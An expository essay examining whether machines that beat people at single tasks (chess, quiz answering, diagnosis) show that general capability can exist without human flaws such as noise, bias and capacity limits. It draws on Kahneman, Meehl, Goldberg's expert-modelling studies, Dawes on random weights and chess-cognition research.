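# Do machines that beat people at single tasks show that general capability can be built without the flaws of human cognition?

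## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do. It has mostly advanced one task at a time, and its machines have overtaken people at some tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In medicine, several programs have scored higher than doctors at diagnosing illnesses from symptoms and test results.

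Some writers argue from such results that the strengths of the human mind may be separable from its weaknesses. Chess players tire and overlook things, quiz contestants forget, and doctors contradict their own earlier opinions, but the machines seem to win without these flaws. If so, engineers might be able to build the strengths one at a time and combine them into a machine with people's general capability but without their flaws. Whether victories at single tasks support this conclusion depends on facts about the machines and about people. It also depends, more than one might expect, on what "general" and "flaw" mean.

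### Narrow systems and general capability

A narrow system is a machine built or trained for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Deep Blue is a clear example. *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on AI as a means of human enhancement, classes it as a "domain-specific" superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that far exceeds people in one field and is no use outside it. AlphaZero, a later program from Google, is slightly less narrow because it plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in full view of its camera, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

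General capability is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Intelligence is often defined in a similar way. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines it as the ability of an agent (anything that acts towards goals) "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

On this definition, general capability is a matter of degree. Almost anything that uses information can succeed in some situations, but nothing finite can succeed in all of them. People, for example, do badly in the deep sea and cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that there are a great many kinds of goal and situation and no neutral way to weight them, so which of two systems is more general may depend on who draws up the list. Others classify generality differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria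 and benchmarks, contrasts a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, which has only two categories, "narrow" and "general", with a 2025 scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which has five levels and reserves the top one for systems that can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Treating generality as a matter of degree suits this report's question better because it allows for the interesting possibility that flaws are absent up to some level of generality and then appear.

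A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many tasks. The main examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. The name describes how people use the model, not how much general capability it has.

### Four kinds of flaw, and the standards behind them

A cognitive flaw is a regular way that human thinking falls short of a stated standard. The kinds that matter to the argument are noise, bias, capacity limits and harmful motives.

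Noise is unwanted variation in judgement. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) imagine a doctor who decides the same case one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. Collins, who blogs about decision-making, reports similar inconsistency among real pathologists. When they judged the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of judgements had a correlation of only 0.63, where perfect consistency would give 1.

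Bias is error that leans in the same direction on average. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote *Noise*, gives the example of several people estimating how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. Nearly all of them guess too low, which is bias, and their guesses differ, which is noise.

An example shows how bias and noise combine. Suppose the kitchen takes ten weeks and three people guess six, seven and eight. The average guess is seven, so the bias is three weeks on the low side. The noise is the scatter of the guesses around seven, and their variance (the average squared distance from their own mean) is ⅔. The squared errors of the guesses are 16, 9 and 4, which average 9⅔. That equals the square of the bias, 9, plus the variance, ⅔. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the general form, which has an extra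 term for whatever nobody could have predicted, and notes that the sum does not work for every way of scoring mistakes. A machine that always answered "seven weeks" would have no noise but would still be three weeks out.

A capacity limit is the most that a mind can hold, attend to or work through. Someone who hears a list of twelve groceries once will probably forget some of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the figure as low as four.

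Harmful motives are drives that lead people to wrong one another, as when a manager hires a cousin over a better candidate. The word "cognitive" doesn't fit them well. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, complain that discussions of "human intelligence" often confuse it with the rest of human psychology, and calling these motives cognitive may be an example. Harmful motives still belong on the list because the argument has a moral version. The philosopher Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, traces such motives to evolution and proposes machines that would have only what is good about humanity.

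Each of these things is a flaw only when judged against a standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the plain fact that a small child cannot run a mile in four minutes from the verdict that the child is not an excellent runner, which needs a standard. Similarly, a person who believes two contradictory things falls short of logic, the kitchen estimate falls short of accuracy, and someone who wants to save money but keeps buying things on impulse falls short of their own goals. Harmful motives fall short of a moral standard. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, lists the usual "yardsticks" as logic, probability theory, decision theory (the theory of choosing well under uncertainty) and game theory, together with a looser idea of behaviour that works well enough for a creature with limited resources.

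The choice of yardstick can decide whether there is an error at all. In a well-known problem by Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. Most people put the chance that it really was Blue at 80%. Probability theory gives

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%,

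because Green cabs are so common that mistaken reports of "Blue" outnumber correct ones. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people neglect the underlying proportions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, some critics replied that the correct answer depends on a theory of witness testimony, which the problem does not supply. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a broader complaint, that Kahneman and Tversky's research programme counts every bias as an error when some biases help people judge well in the surroundings they actually live in. Kahneman and Tversky thought this dispute was merely about words. For the present argument it is more than that, since a machine that lacks a helpful bias has not escaped a flaw.

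A standard may also be impossible to meet, as perfect consistency is for both people and machines. With 140 logically independent beliefs there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. Hahn warns that a machine can seem rational by definition because people associate rationality with cold calculation, but researchers have to test whether its answers contradict one another or serve its user's aims.

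### Four premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument has four premises.

1. Performance: machines outperform people at chess, quiz answering and diagnosis.
2. Separation: these machines have the human strength that the task calls for, without the flaws that accompany it in people.
3. Extension: what engineers did for these strengths they can do for the rest, and they can join the results in one system.
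4. No-return: the flaws do not come back when a system becomes general.

The conclusion is that general capability can exist without the flaws of human cognition.

Match results and test scores settle, or nearly settle, the premise about performance. The details still matter, because beating a world champion differs from scoring a better average than a sample of doctors, and a written case is tidier than a patient.

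The separation premise is harder because it contains two claims, that the machine lacks the flaw and that it has the human strength. The second claim depends on whether the machine reproduces the strength, by doing the task through the same kind of process as people, or replaces it, by reaching the same result through a different process. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, regard chess as largely a case of replacement, because a machine can play it mostly by brute force search, mechanically examining enormous numbers of possible moves and replies. Leaf (2017), in *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI*, reports a talk in which Kahneman saw the machine victory at Go differently. He called Go a game of intuition and thought that AI seemed to be "mimicking" the fast, automatic thinking he called System 1. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, a machine can easily be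 outwardly familiar, meaning that it acts as people do, without being inwardly familiar, meaning that it does so by the same underlying mechanisms.

How a machine wins matters a good deal for this argument. It may not matter to a buyer, and *Defining AI Agents* treats performance, not process, as what counts for general AI. A pocket calculator never forgets to carry the one, but nobody would infer that human number sense could have come without slips, because the calculator has no human number sense. If chess computers are like that, they are evidence that a strength has a substitute, but not that the strength itself can be separated from its flaws. The argument then depends more on the extension premise, because every further strength will need its own substitute and nothing guarantees that there is one.

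So the inner workings of chess programs and Watson are evidence about separation, as are the errors that diagnostic programs share with doctors. The purest test of separation is probably an older one from psychology, in which researchers fit a simple formula to an expert's own judgements and check whether the formula predicts outcomes better than the expert.

In a 2005 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the inventor Ray Kurzweil stated the hope behind extension, that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" as engineers refine and combine their methods. Watson's record after the quiz tests this directly, as does any evidence on whether skill at one task goes with skill at others. Research on whether human errors are an unavoidable result of human abilities bears on both separation and extension. If a strength cannot exist without some flaw, engineers who reproduce the strength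 will get the flaw too.

Only general-purpose models, not narrow systems, can test the no-return premise. An obvious worry about these models is that they learn from what people have written. Sibony raised a version of this worry about algorithms of every kind in the interview with McKinsey Quarterly. An algorithm removes noise because it gives the same judgement every time unless someone changes it, but one that learned from biased human judgements may reproduce their bias. Sibony recommended checking algorithms for bias rather than abandoning them.

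The conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that some general system could lack some human flaws. A general-purpose model that performs as well at the end of a long day as at the start would nearly establish this, even if it had new flaws. The strong reading is that a general system could have all the human strengths and none of the human flaws. No number of wins at separate tasks would prove this, but finding one human strength that cannot exist without its flaw would refute it.

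Taken literally, the strong reading is also false about capacity limits. Anything that processes information is a physical object with finite memory and speed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that erasing even one bit takes a minimum amount of energy. A defender can at most mean that the machine's limits would be so far beyond human ones that they would rarely constrain it.

### Kahneman's version

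Kahneman put forward most of this argument in a few minutes of spoken remarks at a conference on the economics of AI in September 2017. He was a psychologist with a Nobel Prize in economics who had studied human error for about half a century. In the printed version, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), he saw no reason to think that anything will remain that only people can do. He described the brain as a computer made of meat that is extremely noisy and extraordinarily efficient and does many things in parallel, and said "there is no magic there". He attributed AI's apparent limits to the field being at its very beginning, since deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data, had taken off only eight years before. He also thought the field was moving faster than people expected. They had said that a machine would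 need ten years to win at Go, and by his reckoning it took a year or less.

Kahneman's remarks are mainly about noise. He said that people respond differently when shown the same thing twice, so a program that observed a person's choices could make better choices for that person, simply because it would be free of noise. He cited a finding that an equation predicting a clinician's judgements predicts the real outcome better than the clinician does. He concluded that most human error is random noise, not bias, and that organisations should replace people with algorithms whenever they can and otherwise get people to behave more like algorithms.

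Kahneman then described how a novelist planning a book about a love triangle between two humans and a robot had asked him how the robot would differ from the people. He proposed that it would be better at statistics and less taken with stories, have much higher emotional intelligence, and be wiser. He defined wisdom as breadth, or not taking too narrow a view of a problem, and said a robot that had learned enough would have it. People are narrow and noisy thinkers, he said, and "it is very easy to improve upon us."

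All four premises are present, but the support for them is uneven. The finding about clinicians is evidence for separation, at least where the flaw is noise. It gives much less support to the wise robot, because an equation fitted to a clinician's judgements uses the same kind of information the clinician had and looks at the case no more broadly. The claim about breadth therefore needs separate support. "No magic" gives some support to extension, since if the brain is a machine, then machines can have general capability. But the brain has the flaws, so its example doesn't settle whether general capability can exist without them.

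Kahneman offered almost no support for the no-return premise, and one of his asides counts against it. The economist Colin Camerer had suggested at the same conference that human intelligence is like a weak version of artificial intelligence. Kahneman partly disagreed, because he thought overconfidence in people and overconfidence in software come from quite different processes. He may well be right, but he accepts that software can be overconfident, which means a flaw can reappear in a machine through a different process, even if the machine copied nothing from people.

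The phrase "easy to improve upon" requires only the weak reading. The description of a robot that is wiser, more perceptive about feelings and better at statistics comes close to the strong reading.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that emotions, social biases and life in a body are part of what makes human intelligence possible, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that a "pure rationality" could exist without them. Her evidence comes from human minds, so it counts more against the possibility of machines that reproduce human strengths without the flaws than against machines that replace those strengths with something else.

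## Formulas that predict better than the experts they are copied from

Kahneman cited the finding that an equation modeled on a clinician can predict better than the clinician. This bears directly on the separation premise, because researchers kept one part of what particular experts did, removed another, and measured how accuracy changed.

### Clinicians against statistical rules

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who treated patients, began this research in 1954 with a short book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He wanted to know how well clinicians combine many facts about a patient into a forecast. He gathered every study he could find that compared clinicians' forecasts and those of a simple statistical rule with what happened. Camerer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, counts 22 of these studies. In every one, the rule did at least as well as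 the average clinician, although in several the clinicians had extra information. Two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, later remarked that the rule, which psychologists had expected experienced clinicians to beat easily, had turned out to be a ceiling on their performance.

Meehl did not find this very mysterious. He later wrote that a supermarket clerk adds up the prices instead of looking over the heap of groceries and guessing that it comes to about $17. He saw no reason to expect that people could weigh a dozen facts about a patient by eye either.

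*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies of human health and behaviour that had accumulated since. It compared combining information in the head with combining it by a fixed procedure, such as a formula. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) gives the number of studies as 136, whereas Camerer gives 117 and says that clinicians were more accurate on average in only six. On either count, near-ties were common and clinicians rarely did clearly better.

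These comparisons support the performance premise more than the separation premise. The rules generally came from records of earlier patients' outcomes, so a rule could outperform a clinician because its weights were better. That would not show that anyone had separated the clinician's skill from lapses.

### A formula fitted to the clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to test whether a formula copied from an expert's judgements could predict better than the expert. He started with the case of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but seldom learns what the callers went on to do, so there is no record from which to build a rule. Suppose the ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Goldberg thought a formula might improve on this even without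 data on outcomes, because the psychologist gets bored, tired and ill and so doesn't always rate identical callers identically. This random variation can only lower accuracy, and a formula that captured the psychologist's usual way of weighing the facts would not have it.

To test the idea on a task with known answers, Goldberg reused data that Meehl had collected. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or neurosis (an older term for milder disorders such as anxiety). Each patient had filled in the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

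For each of 29 psychologists, Goldberg used linear regression to find the 11 weights, one for each of a patient's scores, that most closely reproduced the psychologist's ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses in this step. He then applied the weights to every patient's scores, which gave the ratings the psychologist would have made by following the same policy every time. Finally, he correlated the psychologist's ratings and the formula's ratings with the diagnoses.

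On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' ratings correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologists they were copied from. Three of the other four tied to two decimal places, and the last did worse by 0.01. The result also held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, the formulas did better in 86% of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, they still did better in 72%.

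Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

The gain was small, however. The best weighted sum of the same scores, with weights fitted to the true diagnoses, reached a correlation of 0.46. Replacing the average psychologist with a formula copied from that psychologist's judgments closed only about a sixth of the gap.

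Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to them did slightly worse, at 0.33. This would be expected if the earlier formulas had predicted better than individual psychologists by removing noise, because averaging the 29 ratings had already removed most of it.

### The mathematics of removing noise

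As in the kitchen example, average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. If noise means the typical size of the scatter (its standard deviation), then a judge with a bias of 2 and a noise of 4 has an error of

2² + 4² = 20.

A perfect copy of the judge's policy, applied the same way every time, keeps the bias but removes the noise, so the error falls from 20 to 2² = 4. This happens without anyone learning anything new about the patients. But a judge with a bias of 4 and a noise of 2 also has an error of 20, and a perfect copy of that judge still has an error of 16. How much a copy helps depends on whether Kahneman's claim that most human error is noise holds for the particular judge and task.

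Goldberg's correlations do not register every kind of bias. A psychologist who rated all the patients two steps too high would have the same correlation as before. What lowers a correlation, apart from noise, is giving the wrong weights to the evidence. Researchers separate these effects with the lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats the judge's answer and the truth as two separate functions of the same cues, a cue being any piece of information such as a test score. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out, the judge's accuracy is

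r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²),

where

- r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth;
- G is the match between two weighted sums of the cues, the one that best predicts the judge and the one that best predicts the truth;
- Rₑ is predictability, or how closely the best weighted sum follows the truth;
- Rₛ is consistency, or how closely a weighted sum follows the judge;
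- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, and is positive if the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum misses.

A formula fitted to the judge is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ is 1, the last term is zero, and the formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ.

A judge might have a match of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.75 in a task with a predictability of 0.6. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.405, and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best weighted sum of these cues would reach 0.6, but the formula falls short because it uses the judge's slightly wrong weights. To beat the formula, the judge would have to know enough that it leaves out to raise C above about 0.26.

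Goldberg's averages were a match of 0.68, a predictability of 0.46, a consistency of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. These imply that imperfect consistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.072, while knowledge outside the weighted sum raised it by about 0.046. The formulas removed both the inconsistency and this real skill, so their lead was the difference, a little under 0.03.

"Consistency" is also a slightly misleading name, because a psychologist who always reacted in the same way to some unusual combination of scores would have an Rₛ below 1 without being noisy. Camerer looked at the few studies in which people had judged the same cases twice, and found that only about 40% of what the formulas left unexplained was noise. The rest was something people did reliably, and it sometimes helps. In a 1990 study by Blattberg and Hoch that Camerer describes, managers forecast product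 sales and coupon use. The part of their forecasts that a formula could not reproduce correlated at about 0.30 with the outcomes, and averaging the managers' forecasts with a statistical model's beat the model alone.

### How well the result has held up

Later reviews confirm Goldberg's result on average. Karelaia and Hogarth collected almost 320,000 judgements from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and the formulas fitted to their judgements would have had 0.64. Most of the tasks were laboratory experiments, many with only two or three cues. The formulas' lead was smaller when the judges had expertise, had a chance to learn the task, or had to work out the cues for themselves.

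Kaufmann and Wittmann included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which the judges received feedback. This left 52 tasks from 35 studies, and the formulas outperformed the judges in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar distortions, which was possible for 31 of the studies, raised the overall gain to 0.23.

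The separation premise is about human strengths, so the figure for experts matters most because they have those strengths. Removing an expert's noise seems to bring a modest benefit at best. Novices benefit more, but they have less of a strength to preserve.

### Random weights do about as well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes pointed out that another comparison is needed to show that Goldberg's formulas contain the psychologists' wisdom without their lapses. Any formula is perfectly consistent, whether or not it is fitted to an expert. If the expert's weights are valuable, they should predict better than weights chosen at random.

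Dawes and Corrigan had made this comparison for five tasks. They put the cues on a common scale, made sure each one counted in the right direction, and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the truth.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
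|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of Illinois graduate students, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

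Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better in all five. Some of the numbers are uncertain. The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee, for instance, comes from only 23 students. But Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, also found that consistently applied random weights reliably outperformed experts' hiring judgements, in three data sets with 847 people in total.

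This happens because moderate changes to the weights barely change the predictions. Suppose two unrelated cues, A and B, vary by the same amount. The formula 2A + B gives A twice the weight of B, and A + 2B does the reverse, but their predictions still have a correlation of (2 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. As long as each cue's weight has the right sign, a wide range of weights will give nearly the same ranking of patients or applicants.

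This makes Goldberg's result weaker evidence that capability can be separated from the flaws of human cognition. The formulas depended on knowledge of which scores to use and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. They did not depend on the psychologists' sense of how much each score matters, since arbitrary weights would have worked about as well.

### What people still have to supply

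Dawes similarly concluded that people are good at picking out and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. One of his examples is a formula for happiness in marriage, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. In one study of 27 couples, it had a correlation of 0.40 with how happy they said they were, although neither rate alone was a significant predictor. The arithmetic is trivial, so the formula's value comes from the choice of those two rates.

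The way cues are coded can even determine whether a formula predicts better than the expert it is copied from. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the formulas fitted to them 72%, the only published case Dawes knew of in which the formulas did not beat the experts. Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the formulas. After that, 72% of the formulas predicted better than the officers they were fitted to. The officers' judgements were the same in both analyses, and the result changed because of Goldberg's decision about how to present the cues.

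A 1972 study by Einhorn found the opposite pattern. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, coded what they saw, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a regression weighted them using the patients' actual survival. Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures show that a formula fitted to the doctors' overall ratings did no better than the doctors. Such a formula makes judgements more consistent, which doesn't help if there is nothing valid in them.

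A formula fitted to an expert's judgments also repeats the mistakes that come from the expert's false beliefs. If a psychologist wrongly takes some harmless score as a sign of psychosis, the formula will consistently do the same. Goldberg's least accurate psychologist had a correlation of 0.14, and the least accurate formula only 0.16. Goldberg quoted an earlier warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that mistakes shared by all the judges would remain in the formula.

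*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) says that algorithms show no noise and are often free from cognitive biases. As Sibony warned, whether they are biased depends on what they learned from. Weights fitted to outcomes can avoid the expert's misconceptions if the outcomes are not themselves human opinions. The outcomes in Goldberg's data were diagnoses of psychosis, which are clinicians' judgements. If those clinicians and the 29 psychologists made the same error, it would have been counted as a correct diagnosis.

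Meehl gave the best-known example of something a formula misses altogether. A statistical rule predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor broke a leg this morning. The rule does not include broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the records, yet anyone who hears about the injury can see that the prediction is now worthless.

Defenders of formulas reasonably reply that people often see decisive exceptions where there are none. If clinicians could reliably tell a decisive exception from a hunch, their extra information should have let them beat the rules in some of the studies Meehl reviewed, and it did not. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's simple formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician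 who had done better than the formula.

That is a good argument for using formulas, but it gives the separation premise little support. Dawes could find no study in which clinicians beat statistical prediction when both had the same codable information, a condition that excludes broken legs. Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that this exclusion matters. The average C was 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenters supplied them, probably because judges in the first case were using information that the researchers had left out of their formulas.

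Seeing that a broken leg matters takes knowledge of legs, cinemas and much else that nobody could list in advance. That is close to what general capability means, and a formula with 11 cues has none of it. The formula replaces one human operation, combining the cues, and people still do the rest.

### Is human judgement badly done machine learning?

Camerer has suggested that the flaws in human judgement might resemble a known fault in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their rules from data. A program that can draw on many factors will fit its training examples very closely, including their chance features, and then do worse on new cases. Engineers call this overfitting and limit it with regularisation, which penalises the program for relying on many factors or for giving them large weights. This usually introduces some bias. Camerer hypothesises that people learn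 from experience in a similar way but regularise badly. On this view, Goldberg's method is a crude form of regularisation, because it keeps the simple part of a clinician's judgement and discards the rest.

Camerer's main evidence is a 1965 experiment by Oskamp. Eight experienced clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real person's life in four stages, and after each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Guessing would have got 20% right. The readers got 26% right after the first few sentences and 28% after about five pages, not a significant improvement. Meanwhile, their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Camerer compares this to an overfitted program, whose accuracy on its training examples keeps rising as it uses more factors while its accuracy on new cases does not.

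He also describes an admissions director who believes that students who play music do well at college. The director admits a student who drums in a punk band, and the student drops out. The director ought to put less weight on music, but instead decides that drummers are different from other musicians, which leaves the original belief intact. Another director might blame punk. Both are now more confident and agree with each other less than before, so failing to learn from one mistake has produced both overconfidence and noise.

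If Camerer is right, these flaws come from a poor method of learning that engineers already know something about improving. That would support the separation premise, because the ability to learn from cases would not need the overconfidence that accompanies it in people. But he offers the idea as a speculative research programme, proposing to do machine learning badly on purpose and see whether its mistakes look like human ones.

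Kahneman accepted that one could model some human overconfidence as overfitting, but he thought the underlying processes were quite different. Oskamp's results do not settle the matter, because they would fit equally well if readers simply grow more confident as a life story becomes more vivid, without anything like overfitting. Camerer's proposed test might not settle it either, because similar mistakes can have different causes. Goldberg's formulas, for example, can closely match a clinician's ratings even if the clinician has never computed a weighted sum. If Kahneman is right about the processes, a cure for overfitting would improve the software without showing that human overconfidence can be separated from human learning.

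## Chess: whether the machine has the player's strength or a different one

Unlike Goldberg's formulas, a chess program does the whole task, so it could be evidence about a complete human skill. Psychologists have also studied chess players for about eighty years, so there is a fairly detailed account of human strength to compare the machines with.

### How strong players find their moves

In the middle of a chess game, a player has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about as many replies to each. No person can examine more than a tiny share of the positions that might follow. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that people examine two positions a second. Yet grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, often see a good move almost at once.

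The usual explanation of how strong players find a good move is that they recognise it. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this line of research in the 1940s. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that players store common groupings of pieces in memory as single units, or chunks. Their best-known evidence was that a master who glances at a position from a real game can put most of the pieces back in place, but loses nearly all of this advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random.

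*Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes how later researchers developed the theory. With practice, players acquire more chunks and tell them apart more finely. They also learn to connect chunks with actions, so a pattern brings a plausible move to mind, which the player then checks by looking a few moves ahead. Chunks also partly make up for the limits of short-term memory, because a player can remember a king with a rook and three pawns around it as a single item.

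Recognition can also mislead. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. Bilalić and colleagues tested strong players with a position that White could win in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every young player learns, in which White gives up the queen to make a black piece block its own king's escape. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win.

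All the players noticed the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter win. Every grandmaster found the three-move win, as did 50% of the international masters, one title below, and 18% of the masters, but none of the candidate masters did. The researchers then showed those who had failed almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. They all found the three-move win this time, so they had already been capable of finding it.

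To measure the effect, the researchers gave the second position to weaker players. Masters who could see the smothered mate did about as well as club players who could not, though the club players were three standard deviations weaker. A player that much weaker would normally have no chance in a game. Twelve other experts badly underestimated the effect. After seeing both solutions, they guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

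Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked eye movements to find out why. Players who believed they were searching for alternatives kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for their first idea. This bias isn't simply a defect, because it produces fast answers in familiar situations. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that it also has limits, since all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. The danger is greatest when the first idea is good enough that nothing shows the player a better one is needed.

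The Einstellung effect depends on the player's strength, since a player who had never learned the smothered mate could not be distracted by it. Among these experts, though, the better players were less prone to the effect, although the statistical model that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to their results gave an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding the shorter win. A second experiment, with more ordinary positions, showed the same trend. The effect is a good test case for the separation premise because it comes from recognition itself, unlike tiredness, which comes from having a body.

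### Deep Blue: calculation in place of recognition

Deep Blue chose its moves by building a search tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply is a branch from there, and so on to some depth. The program scored the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the value of the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would always pick its best branch, until it had a score for every move it could make now.

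Deep Blue's evaluation function resembles the weighted sums of the previous section on a much larger scale, and people again supplied the cues. Silver, Hubert and colleagues write in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that strong players and programmers built such functions by hand and carefully tuned the weights. So Deep Blue contained human chess knowledge, but it applied that knowledge to an enormous number of positions that no person would have looked at.

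The size of the tree is the main obstacle. With 35 moves at each turn, looking eight half-moves ahead (four turns for each side) gives

35⁸ ≈ 2.25 trillion lines of play.

Programs cut this down with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has established that move A leads to an even game at worst. It turns to move B and finds that the first reply it examines wins its queen. It can drop B immediately without examining the other 34 replies, because B is already worse than A and further replies can only make it look worse still. If the program always happened to examine the best move first, the number of lines it had to evaluate would fall to

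35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 ≈ 3 million.

Pruning of this kind never changes the answer, because the program skips only what it has proved irrelevant. A human player skips moves because they do not look promising, which is sometimes a mistake.

IBM's engineers also designed special chess chips and ran hundreds of them in parallel. Schaeffer gives Deep Blue's speed in the 1997 match as 200 million positions a second. At that speed, searching the full tree of 2.25 trillion lines would take about three hours, and searching the ideally pruned one about a sixtieth of a second. Real programs fall between the two because they have to guess which move to examine first.

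A machine like this can easily solve the position that defeated the masters. A checkmate in three moves takes five half-moves, and one in five moves takes nine, so a program that deepens its search one half-move at a time will find the three-move win first. Even without pruning, there are only about 53 million lines of five half-moves, which Deep Blue could search in roughly a quarter of a second. The result doesn't depend on how often the smothered mate has appeared in other games.

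But this is weak evidence for separation. The Einstellung effect arises when a stored pattern directs attention, and Deep Blue did not choose its moves by recognising patterns in that way. Like a pocket calculator, it avoided the flaw because it lacked the ability that produces it. Its substitute for that ability also had weaknesses. In *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that traditional engines make few obvious mistakes but "can drift" in positions that have no calculable solution. Those are the positions where players speak of feeling or intuition.

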